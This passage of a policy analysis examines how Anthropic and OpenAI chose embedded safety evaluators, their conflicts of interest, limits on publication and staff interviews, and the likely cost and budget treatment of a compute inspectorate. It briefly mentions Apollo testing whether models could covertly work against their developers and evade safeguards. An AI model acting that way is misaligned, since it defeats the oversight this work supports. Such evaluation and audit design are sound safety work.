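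New evaluators start with fewer privileges so that Anthropic can find out whether they are competent and can keep a secret. This is reasonable, but it also gives them a reason to be agreeable, since Anthropic decides who moves up. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists what Anthropic thinks evaluators of the most advanced models need: expertise, independence, enough access and freedom to publish. Evaluators at the first level don't have freedom to publish.

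Six people may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He points out that large banks get whole teams of examiners. The NRC puts only two resident inspectors at most nuclear plants, but they have specialist colleagues elsewhere and a long list of procedures to follow. METR's team also has to work out what to look for.

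### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

Anthropic's first announced partner was the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. The work includes red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in building capacity over the next five years. That averages $200 million a year each, 20 times the yearly budget of CAISI, the US government's AI testing center. The $1 billion isn't a fee, and it doesn't show how much Anthropic is paying for the evaluations.

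Anthropic is paying its evaluator, Accenture, directly for now, but it has said that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that Anthropic had already proposed this in a policy framework in June.

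Accenture also buys and sells Anthropic's products. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that about 30,000 Accenture employees would receive training on Claude, its AI model, and that tens of thousands of Accenture's developers would get Claude Code, its programming tool. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety* reports that Accenture launched a security product powered by Claude in March 2026. Accenture projected that its work with its main AI partners, including Anthropic and OpenAI, would more than double in the coming year.

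On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter about what independence should mean. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, who did some of the most important early work on neural networks. The Straits Times reports three minimum conditions from the letter:

- AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator.
- The evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with them.
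- The evaluator should accept no payment or other reward that depends on its findings.

Accenture seems to fail the second condition. It earns money from helping businesses use Claude, so it could lose business if a harsh report made Claude harder to sell, even if Anthropic paid it the same fee regardless of the findings. Accenture might also want to stay on good terms with Anthropic to protect its consulting work.

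Pooled funding wouldn't remove this conflict of interest. Even if a central fund paid the evaluation fees, Accenture would still be a large customer and partner of the company it was evaluating. The Gujarat experiment doesn't show that a pool would help an auditor with this much other business at stake.

Anthropic defends the choice partly by citing Accenture's experience of how businesses use AI, which comes from the same consulting work that creates the conflict. It justifies paying directly by citing the "importance and urgency of this work". It also says that the evaluators don't reduce its own responsibility for safety and that the partnership leaves it free to bring in others. Marc Warner, who runs Faculty, says in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* that "independence and transparency are critical". None of these replies addresses Accenture's other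 income from AI companies. Keeping Faculty's staff and pay separate from the consulting business would help somewhat, but the same shareholders would own both.

### METR's donors, friends and free credits

METR avoids most of these problems because it is funded by donations. It says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and it was already planning to use its own funds when it negotiated with Anthropic in September.

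David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, still doubts METR's independence from Anthropic. According to The Straits Times, he objects to METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Clubic says critics also point to METR's origins in the AI safety movement, which has links to Anthropic. METR's reply about funding doesn't fully answer these criticisms, because many AI safety researchers know each other or have worked together, and people can go easy on friends without being paid to.

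However, METR's recent work on Anthropic doesn't look especially lenient. On November 5, while Anthropic was preparing to go public, METR published an analysis of about 11 weeks of the company's internal data. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* says METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier. METR also said that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The finding was awkward for Anthropic because its chief executive had just called for a slowdown. One critical report can't rule out bias, but it is better evidence than METR's personal connections.

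METR accepts free access to AI models, and credits to run them, from the companies it works with. Its inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, conducted with Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, used roughly $400,000 of free OpenAI credits, although the inquiry was about OpenAI's own agents. The investigators had so much material to read that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", as Mother Jones quotes their report. Presumably OpenAI's models did a lot of that reading.

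METR says it takes no payment for its evaluations, and it also uses the credits for research and engineering. Free credits seem compatible with the researchers' letter too, as long as they don't depend on the findings. But a nonprofit that needs $400,000 of computing for its next inquiry has a reason to stay on good terms with the supplier. Humans also have to catch the AI agents' mistakes. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. And a company's own model may be a poor choice for finding that company's failures.

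METR and Redwood depended on OpenAI for access even more than for computing. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but ended up spending six, over three trips. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last trip, after pointing out gaps. They praised the access they eventually got and stood by their findings. But according to The Indian Express, they also said they had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

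An evaluator who refuses a company's money can still have a reason to hold back criticism, because the company decides whether to invite her again. An inspector with a legal right of entry would not depend on that invitation.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes the terms that OpenAI and the assessors published:

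| Assessor | Assignment | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months testing whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | Looks for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
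| Transluce | Spends six weeks checking how good OpenAI's own tests of model behavior are | Can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Examines what happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings |

The assignments are useful. METR, for example, can set its own priorities within the training run and search for failures that OpenAI's monitors missed. OpenAI hopes to bring Transluce back with broader access for about eight weeks in early 2027, and has provisionally agreed to a second METR assessment.

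But none of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which Mowshowitz considers the main purpose of an embedded evaluator. He also thinks Goodfire's work looks a lot like a contractor's. According to a report he cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion, and Goodfire turned the company down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an inspectorate would still be unwise to hire a firm that the inspected company might try to buy again.

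Anthropic and OpenAI both chose their own evaluators. At OpenAI, the company's control often goes down to individuals. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessor's team and chooses which employees the team can speak to. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright violations, which OpenAI denies.)

### Talking to employees

Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI approves a list of employees whom the assessors can speak to. If someone who isn't on the list contacts them, the assessors must bring in OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. An employee who wanted to report a problem that her manager was hiding would probably not contact Apollo on those terms.

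If an approved employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can't publish it on that basis alone. It has to find independent evidence or ask OpenAI to confirm the information in a formal statement. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

This rule has some merit, since employees can be mistaken or have a grudge, and a report shouldn't treat gossip as fact. The right to disclose a refusal also makes refusing embarrassing. But OpenAI finds out what Apollo has heard and may be able to guess who said it, while readers of the report might learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

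Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees. She also said that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She argued that interviews matter because employees tell evaluators what they are missing.

OpenAI replies that nobody has set standards for embedded evaluations yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It says assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list, and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally. OpenAI's announcement also describes access to source code, training data and monitoring systems, which would be hard to get in an ordinary audit.

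Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired see the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asked his colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" All three had worked closely with the outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI said the firings involved improper sharing of information during an outside collaboration on safety. Whether or not OpenAI was right, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

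In October, METR proposed a better rule, under which AI companies would allow private interviews with staff. Anthropic seems closer to this, since it encourages employees to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague working on the same risks.

### Control over publication

Evaluators nearly lost their promised freedom to publish during the negotiations. Amodei had said they should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But as recently as October 5, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, two people told Reuters for the article in The Indian Express. By October 8, Anthropic had apparently softened its position with some evaluators, and a week later it announced that METR could publish without a veto.

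Both companies dispute parts of this account. Anthropic said the account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. It did reserve the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was asking only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions.

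The companies have good reason to protect their secrets, since an evaluator who knows how a leading model works could be very valuable to a competitor. One of Reuters' sources said the measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Barring evaluators from working at two companies at once would protect secrets without much harm to the evaluation, but having an employee watch would make confidential interviews impossible.

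Rumman Chowdhury, who leads the AI evaluation group Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that companies can use their control over access to influence what evaluators report. Even without a threat, an evaluator can understand that it might lose access after a critical report.

Redactions can also make a published finding hard to check. In METR's November report on Anthropic, redactions limited how much detail METR could give about the company's acceleration. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded this in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that revealing exactly what was driving the speedup would expose commercial secrets and give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. He also said this project had started well before the embedded evaluations and was separate from them.

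McCandlish's second reason is serious, and it would also apply to some government reports. But the public has to trust METR's estimate without seeing the evidence, and Anthropic decided which evidence to remove. A government agency could read the unredacted report and check whether the removals were justified.

### The White House Accord

The main national agreement on these audits leaves most details to the companies. President Trump and leading AI executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence in late September. The accord is voluntary, and its measures include internal controls, a board committee and an outside auditor or evaluator.

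The Indian Express reports that the accord doesn't specify how the reviews should work. A company could therefore choose its own auditor, pay it directly, approve the auditor's interviews and still claim to be complying. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI cites the accord in its announcement of the four assessors. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI is plausibly complying with the accord, but he takes its silence about Altman's earlier, stronger promise as a sign that the company is backing away from that promise.

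The board committee could make the auditor somewhat more independent, depending on what it does. In US financial auditing, a committee of independent directors hires a listed company's auditor, sets its fee and oversees its work, so the managers who prepared the accounts don't control the auditor. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 set these rules after the Enron accounting scandal, and also bars auditors from selling most consulting to the companies they audit. AI companies could adopt both rules without waiting for Congress. However, directors mainly look after shareholders, who can gain from keeping a safety problem quiet.

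In October, Trump named Jay Clayton to head a new Super Intelligence Force. Clayton knows this model well because he used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces the Sarbanes-Oxley rules. To strengthen the accord, the force could start by publishing a list of acceptable auditors and assigning one to each company. Companies could still refuse because the accord is voluntary, but they would have to do so openly.

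### Illinois and California

Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires annual audits of AI developers from 2028. Unlike the accord, a legal duty prevents a company from quietly stopping the audits after a bad one. But when the law requires an audit, the company normally hires and pays the auditor. The court order in Gujarat used this arrangement, with poor results. Illinois has until 2028 to consider who should assign the auditors.

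The 2025 version of California's AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enroll with a state agency and give people a way to report auditors' misconduct. A public register would help remove dishonest auditors, particularly if the agency investigated the complaints, but it wouldn't by itself stop a company from choosing the most lenient registered auditor.

The 2025 version of SB 813 would have the state designate private organizations to certify that AI developers meet safety standards. A certified developer would get some protection in lawsuits over harm its AI caused. That gives companies a reason to volunteer, but also a reason to look for an easy certifier, much as some banks have gained from switching regulators. The state could reduce this problem by assigning certifiers to developers, or by testing a sample of certified models itself and withdrawing the designation of any certifier that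 had missed serious problems.

A state that wanted to bar the conflicts seen in autumn 2026 would need rules about more than ownership and fees. Accenture's conflict comes from selling an AI company's products, METR's comes from receiving free credits and needing to be invited back, and Goodfire's comes from a possible buyout. A disclosure rule could cover all of these with little burden. A ban makes the most sense for consulting and resale, because large firms can usually find other clients.

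### What a compute inspectorate could copy

An embedded evaluator and a compute inspector would see different parts of the same activity. METR's team works inside a developer and can ask researchers what they are training. It has little reason to visit the data centers, many of which belong to cloud companies that rent chips to developers. A compute inspector could count every chip there but might not know why a customer was renting them.

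Combining what evaluators and inspectors know would help expose undeclared computing. If a developer's internal records showed training runs that used 50 million chip-hours in a quarter, but it had declared only 30 million to the inspectorate, someone should ask where the other 20 million came from. Agreements like METR's, however, bind evaluators to keep the company's information confidential. A compute law would have to let the inspectorate request such totals directly or require evaluators to report discrepancies.

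Access to compute information could become a problem. Anthropic cites details of its computing and training as examples of information too commercially sensitive to publish, but compute isn't on the list of things it withholds from METR. OpenAI has more room to refuse, because its agreement with Apollo lets it withhold information for reasons of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection". A company could easily argue that the size and layout of its clusters fall under the last two. A compute inspectorate couldn't accept such an exception, because its job is to check those details, but it could agree not to publish them.

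The ban on seeing customer data would also have to change. METR can study Anthropic's models without reading customers' conversations, but an inspector who samples workload records can't skip all customer work, because an operator could label a secret training run as customer work. At a site with 10,000 chips, exempting a third of the work would leave 2.4 million chip-hours a month unchecked. The sealed evaluation systems that Cankaya proposes could confirm, without showing anyone the customer's data, that a job wasn't training a large model.

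The METR agreement's rule on redactions is worth copying for public reports. For chip counts, it would be easy to define in advance which categories of information could be redacted, such as floor plans, customer names and the exact number of chips in each hall. The inspectorate would get the full report and the public a redacted one, and the inspectors could say if they thought an operator had removed too much.

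OpenAI's rule about confirming what employees say would be a poor fit for compute inspectors. Suppose a technician tells an inspector that a truck took away two racks of chips on Sunday night. She should be able to go to the racks, check the serial numbers and look at Sunday's gate camera footage without first asking the operator for a statement. For this to work, she needs to be able to choose whom she interviews and speak to them alone, and the law has to protect the technician from being fired for talking to her.

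Compute inspectors also need longer assignments. A six-week study can find weaknesses in a set of tests, but an operator could wait six weeks before moving its chips. Short contracts also leave evaluators hoping for more work, as Transluce presumably is, since OpenAI has already raised the possibility of a second assignment with better access. A compute inspector should serve a fixed term that the operator cannot end or extend, and should have her own computing budget so that she never needs to borrow the operator's chips to check its work.

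## What a compute inspectorate would cost, and the questions for a budget committee

A national inspectorate that visited 60 large data centers would cost something like $42 million a year. No country has run one, so this figure depends on assumptions that are partly guesses:

1. Each of the 60 declared sites gets four visits a year from a team of four inspectors, who stay for five working days. That takes 60 × 4 × 4 × 5 = 4,800 inspector-days.
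2. Each inspector spends 120 days a year at sites and the rest preparing, training and writing reports. The inspectorate therefore needs 40 inspectors.
3. Inspectors need colleagues who analyze records, maintain equipment, handle legal disputes and run the office. Counting 2.5 posts for every inspector, including her own, gives 100 posts.
4. A post costs about $418,000 a year. BIS's request for fiscal 2027 works out at that amount, with $450 million for 1,077 positions.

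If the sites split the bill equally, each would pay about $0.7 million a year, or roughly 0.02% of the price of the chips at a site with 100,000 H100s.

Stationing two resident inspectors at every site, as the NRC does at most nuclear plants, would take 120 inspectors and 300 posts. This would cost about $125 million a year, or $2.1 million per site, and most nights there would still be no inspector on site. Keeping one inspector at the gate around the clock would take about six people per site and roughly triple the cost, though gate staff would probably need fewer analysts to support them.

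### Which assumptions matter most

The cost per post has the best support. It is close to the $390,000 per expert in the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *BIS Strategic Talent Recruitment to Enhance National Guardrails for Technological Handling Act* (2026), for a bill that would let BIS hire up to 25 technical experts at senior federal pay. That figure covers salaries, benefits and operating expenses.

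The cost per post is similar at the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that inspects the firms that audit listed companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2026) approved a budget of $362.1 million for the board this year. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move* reports that the board expected its staff to fall from 864 to 817 over the year. Dividing the budget by the average of those two figures gives about $431,000 per post.

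New enforcement staff may cost more than the average employee. The expansion Kessler described to Congress would add $179 million and 370 posts to BIS's enforcement unit, or $484,000 per post. The NRC's figure of about $500,000 already includes support staff, so multiplying it by 2.5 would count those staff twice.

The ratio of 2.5 posts per inspector also looks reasonable. If the IAEA has about 800 people in its safeguards department and 300 of them are inspectors, its ratio is 2.7.

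The number of field days is much less certain. The NRC expects 1,481 hours of direct work a year from each person, or about 185 eight-hour days, so 120 days at sites would leave 65 for preparation and reports. But IAEA inspectors seem to average only about 47 days in the field. They travel all over the world, so a domestic inspectorate should manage more. Still, a committee should ask for evidence on the number of field days before arguing about salaries, because using the IAEA's figure more than doubles the cost.

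Here is what happens when one assumption changes and the others stay the same:

| Change | Inspectors | Posts | Cost per year | Levy per site |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40 | 100 | $42 million | $0.7 million |
| Two inspectors for two days per visit | 8 | 20 | $8 million | $0.1 million |
| $484,000 per post | 40 | 100 | $48 million | $0.8 million |
| Back-checks that repeat a fifth of visits | 48 | 120 | $50 million | $0.8 million |
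| 120 sites | 80 | 200 | $84 million | $0.7 million |
| 47 field days per inspector | 102 | 255 | $107 million | $1.8 million |
| Two resident inspectors per site, no visits | 120 | 300 | $125 million | $2.1 million |

Even the cheapest inspectorate could do some useful work. Two inspectors could probably check 300 randomly chosen serial numbers in two days, which is usually enough to reveal a 1% shortfall. But they wouldn't have time to examine seals, cameras and cabling properly, and an agency with 20 posts would have hardly any specialists.

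Higher pay for experts would add little to the total cost. If 20 of the 100 posts went to workload specialists and each cost an extra $200,000 a year, the total would rise by $4 million, or about 10%. That is worth paying if the inspectorate couldn't otherwise hire anyone who understands AI training.

### Whether the bill provides any money

A bill can create an inspectorate without funding it, because the appropriations committees decide how much money an authorized program gets. CBO lists the cost of such bills as "spending subject to appropriation" and usually assumes that Congress will provide the full amount.

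Agencies also spend slowly. CBO's *H.R. 5351* covers a science bill that would authorize $5.3 billion over five years. CBO expected agencies to spend only $2.8 billion of that in that time, even if Congress appropriated all of it.

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), would establish CAISI in law and have licensed private organizations audit developers of the most advanced models. According to the compliance website Tech Jack Solutions, the draft would authorize $100 million a year for the center from fiscal 2027 to 2029. That is ten times its current budget and more than twice the estimate for visiting 60 sites.

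The $12 million estimate for the Chip Security Act is a poor guide to the cost of an inspection program because it doesn't include staff to count chips. CBO's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) bases it on ten more BIS employees, at $240,000 each in pay and benefits, who would write regulations, process license applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports.

Spending from an annual appropriation is called discretionary. If the founding law itself lets the inspectorate spend money without a further vote, that spending is mandatory (CBO calls it direct spending). Nearly all the spending in CBO's estimates for the two BIS bills is discretionary.

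CBO put both bills' costs under national defense. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) likewise classed $239 million of the $303 million requested as defense-related. A committee should find out whether a domestic inspectorate would also be classed as defense, since that affects which other programs it would compete with for money.

### Whether a levy counts as revenue, and who may spend it

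Operators would pay the same $42 million under any levy, but the federal budget could record the money as revenue or as an offset to spending. The government normally counts compulsory payments, such as taxes and fines, as revenue, and business-like charges as offsets. Congress can also pass a law that counts a compulsory fee as an offset, as it has for the NRC.

When a levy counts as revenue, CBO assumes that it lowers taxable income, so the government collects less in income and payroll taxes. Blocker (2025), in *Saved by the Byrd Rule*, puts this loss at about 25% of the PCAOB's levy. At that rate, a $42 million compute levy would bring in about $31 million of net revenue, while the inspectorate's spending would count in full. The inspectorate would appear to add $10 million a year to the deficit even though operators paid for all of it.

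Congress also has to decide whether the inspectorate can keep the fees it collects. Section 3302 of title 31 of the U.S. Code generally requires officials to deposit the money they receive in the Treasury. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science, and Related Agencies* (2026), a draft bill, would exempt $12 million in fees from this rule so the International Trade Administration could keep and use them. But that exemption is in a one-year spending bill. To avoid a yearly vote, the inspectorate would need a permanent exemption in its founding law.

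Fines are an even less dependable source of income. CBO counts export penalties as revenue and says an agency can spend only part of them without a new appropriation. It expected the Chip Security Act to raise less than $500,000 in penalties through 2036, because very few additional people would break the law. That estimate gives little support to the Commerce Secretary's promise that enforcement agents will pay for themselves, although he was talking about all export enforcement.

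For a $42 million inspectorate, the main options compare like this:

| | Appropriation, like BIS | Appropriation repaid by fees, like the NRC | Levy with permanent spending power, like the PCAOB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Congress votes on the budget each year | Yes | Yes | No |
| Spending in the federal budget | $42 million, discretionary | About zero after fees | $42 million, mandatory |
| Revenue in the federal budget | None | None | About $31 million after the tax effect |
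| Routine visits in a shutdown | Stop, unless money is left over | Stop, unless money is left over | Continue |

The NRC's funding method would appeal most to a committee that is worried about the deficit, but inspectors who are concerned about being paid on time would prefer the PCAOB's.

### The attempt to abolish the audit board

Congress created the PCAOB through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and the board funds most of its work through a pooled levy. For 2026, it planned to raise $306 million, with $280.3 million from listed companies and $25.7 million from brokers and dealers. The audit firms it inspects pay only smaller fees, so they have little financial influence over it.

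The levy also seemed safe from Congress because the board doesn't need an appropriation to spend its receipts. CFA Institute's *Dismantling the PCAOB Through Reconciliation Violates the Byrd Rule* (2025), a letter from academics and former board members, quotes the law, under which those receipts "shall not be considered public monies of the United States".

In 2025 the board nearly lost the levy anyway. The House Committee on Financial Services had to find at least $1 billion of deficit reduction over ten years, and its *Fact Sheet* (2025) proposed to "redirect" the board's power to collect fees. The plan would have ended the levy and moved the board's work to the SEC within a year.

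The Congressional Research Service's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2025) reports that CBO scored this as a saving of $771 million. The calculation went roughly like this, using Blocker's figures:

1. Closing the board would reduce federal spending by $3.2 billion over ten years. CBO counts the board's spending even though the law says the money isn't public.
2. Ending the levy would lose $3.3 billion of revenue.
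3. Companies that no longer paid the levy would have more taxable income, which would bring back about a quarter of the lost revenue and leave a loss of about $2.4 billion.
4. The difference between $3.2 billion and $2.4 billion is a saving of about $0.8 billion.

The SEC would still have needed money to inspect auditors, and CBO expected it to charge fees of a similar size. But those fees and the spending they paid for would depend on future appropriations, so CBO, following its rules, left them out of its estimate. The letter from academics and former board members calls the saving illusory. This seems right, because if companies paid the same fees to the SEC, their taxable income wouldn't rise.

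Levy-funded bodies attract this kind of proposal because of reconciliation, a fast-track procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget bills with a simple majority. Reconciliation covers mandatory spending and revenue, so abolishing a levy-funded body can help a committee reach its target, while cutting an agency's annual appropriation generally can't. The same House bill would have cut the cap on the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding, which comes from the Federal Reserve, from $823 million to $249 million. It would also have limited the Treasury's levy on large banks for financial research to about $16 million a year, down from $124 million.

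The House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214. The Journal of Accountancy's *Elimination of PCAOB can't remain in budget bill, Senate official rules* reports that the Senate parliamentarian then ruled against the plan to eliminate the PCAOB, because it changed policy and not just the budget. Under the Senate's Byrd rule, the plan would have needed 60 votes to stay in the bill, so it came out.

The SEC has since put pressure on the board without any new law. It approves the board's budget and levy each year, and for 2026 it approved a 9.4% smaller budget and an 18.4% smaller levy. The chair's pay fell by 52% and the other members' by 42%. The SEC also removed four of the five board members, according to Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. It can remove members at will because in 2010 the Supreme Court struck down their protection from dismissal.

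SEC chairman Paul Atkins says the levy "functions as a tax" and that the board must spend it carefully. That's fair, and audits may not suffer from a 9% cut. But a compute inspectorate with the same structure would answer to whoever approved its levy. If the president could replace that person at will, the levy would protect inspectors from Congress but do very little to protect them from the White House.

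A compute levy would be a less tempting target in reconciliation because it is smaller. Abolishing a $42 million levy would score as a saving of about $100 million over ten years, a small part of the total for a committee that needs $1 billion. Operators might still lobby to abolish it if they disliked the inspections.

### What happens in a shutdown

Appropriations are often late. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five of its bills for fiscal 2027 on November 12, six weeks after the year began.

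Compute inspectors could keep working through a lapse in funding if they had a modest reserve, like BIS's carry-over money. The shutdown in the fall of 2025 lasted 43 days, and an inspectorate with an annual budget of $42 million would spend about $5 million in that time. Without the reserve, operators would know that no inspectors would visit during a shutdown. Cameras and seals would still record what happened, as long as the law let the equipment keep running, and inspectors could review the footage when they returned.

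The PCAOB doesn't need an appropriation, but the 2025 shutdown still affected it. According to the SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026), the shutdown made the SEC miss its deadline for responding to the board's draft budget. The SEC approved the final budget on January 22, three weeks into the budget year. A compute law could let the inspectorate's previous budget continue automatically whenever the approving agency is late.

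The White House budget office has also decided that the board's money is subject to sequestration, the automatic cuts that Congress created in 2011. For 2026 this withholds $20.6 million, or 5.7% of the board's budget. The board gets the money a year later, so the shortfall mainly affects the first year. A new $42 million inspectorate subject to the same rule would start about $2.4 million short, enough to fund six posts.

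### What the bill would cost operators

CBO also estimates whether a bill's requirements would cost private companies more than a legal threshold, $214 million a year in 2026. Exceeding the threshold doesn't block a bill, but opponents would cite the cost.

Export rules tend to stay under the threshold because CBO doesn't treat new license conditions as mandates. Its reasoning is that exporters need a license to sell advanced chips abroad and have no right to one. The audits and location trackers that the Chip Security Act might require therefore don't count toward the threshold. The bill's only private-sector mandate is a duty for certain companies without licenses to provide information, which CBO expects to cost little.

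A domestic inspection law couldn't use this exception, since companies don't need an export license to run chips in Texas. Both the levy and the operators' spending on escorts and record-keeping would count as costs. At the INF Treaty's two gates, hosting inspectors cost the United States about 1.7 times as much as sending them, using the midpoint of each estimated range. At that ratio, operators would pay a total of about $112 million a year for the visits, or $334 million for resident inspectors. The true costs would probably be lower, because American inspectors wouldn't need translators or guards to stop them from spying. But a committee considering resident inspectors should expect a total near the threshold.

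Limits on using chips would cost far more than inspections. CBO's *H.R. 8283* (2026), an estimate for a sanctions bill, includes companies' lost income in the cost of a ban. An operator that had to switch off 100,000 chips it rents out for $2 an hour each would lose $4.8 million a day and pass the threshold in about 45 days. The committee should therefore ask for separate cost estimates for the inspections and the limits. Otherwise opponents could blame the inspectors for the whole amount.

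### Whether contractors save money

When an agency doesn't hire someone, it saves closer to CBO's $240,000 for pay and benefits than the full $418,000 cost of a government post. The larger figure includes offices, computer systems and managers that the inspectorate would need anyway, so comparing contractors with it overstates the savings from using them.

Officials also have to supervise the contractors. Votkinsk had five to seven officials for about 23 contractors. At that ratio and $240,000 per official, supervision adds $52,000 to $73,000 per contractor. To save the government money, a firm would have to charge less than roughly $170,000 to $190,000 a year for each inspector. That might be possible for people who read serial numbers or watch a gate, but it seems very unlikely for machine-learning engineers. The Hughes contract came to about $210,000 per position in the late 1980s, which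 would be well over $500,000 now. However, Hughes also had to supply cooks and send everyone to the Soviet Union.

Contractors make more sense for temporary work. The inspectorate will need extra people to do the first full count at 60 sites, and hiring them permanently would be wasteful.

Employing the inspectors through a nonprofit probably wouldn't save much either. In 2023 the average PCAOB employee cost $268,542 and the average SEC employee $281,344, according to Blocker, a difference of less than 5%.

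### Equipment, clearances and foreign sites

The $42 million probably doesn't include enough for equipment, because most BIS employees don't install cameras or network taps. If the equipment cost $500,000 per site and lasted five years, it would add $6 million a year, though this is only a guess. The inspectorate would also need its own chips to re-run sampled jobs. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would cost about $30 million, or $7.5 million a year if it lasted four years, before electricity and a secure building.

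It would be safer for the inspectorate to buy and own the cameras and seals, and recover the cost through the levy, than for operators to buy them. Having operators buy the equipment would make the inspectorate's budget look smaller, but the inspectorate would then have to trust equipment that the inspected company had chosen and perhaps altered.

Security clearances are cheap compared with salaries. The government agency that runs background checks charges other agencies several thousand dollars for a top-secret investigation, so clearing all 100 people would cost well under $1 million. The delay is a bigger problem than the fee, because an investigation can take many months, during which the inspectorate would be paying people who can't yet see classified records. It could start them on counting chips, which shouldn't require a clearance at most commercial sites.

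Foreign visits are also affordable if the host government allows them. If flights and hotels cost $5,000 per inspector per trip, four visits a year by a team of four would add $80,000 for each foreign site. Permanent posts abroad would cost much more because the agency would also have to pay for housing and security.

A charge on chip sales could pay for visits to foreign data centers, as the PCAOB's levy pays for inspections abroad. Foreign companies listed in the United States pay the levy, and the board uses the money to inspect their auditors. According to the letter from academics and former board members, the board inspected 78 foreign audit firms in 2024 and has arrangements covering 58 jurisdictions, including China.

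The letter's signatories argue that the board's nonprofit status was essential for reaching these agreements, but some of them used to run the board and so have a reason to praise its structure. A 2020 law threatened to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges if China kept the inspectors out, and China gave the inspectors full access in 2022. A nonprofit employer may have made this easier for China to accept, but the threat of delisting probably mattered more.
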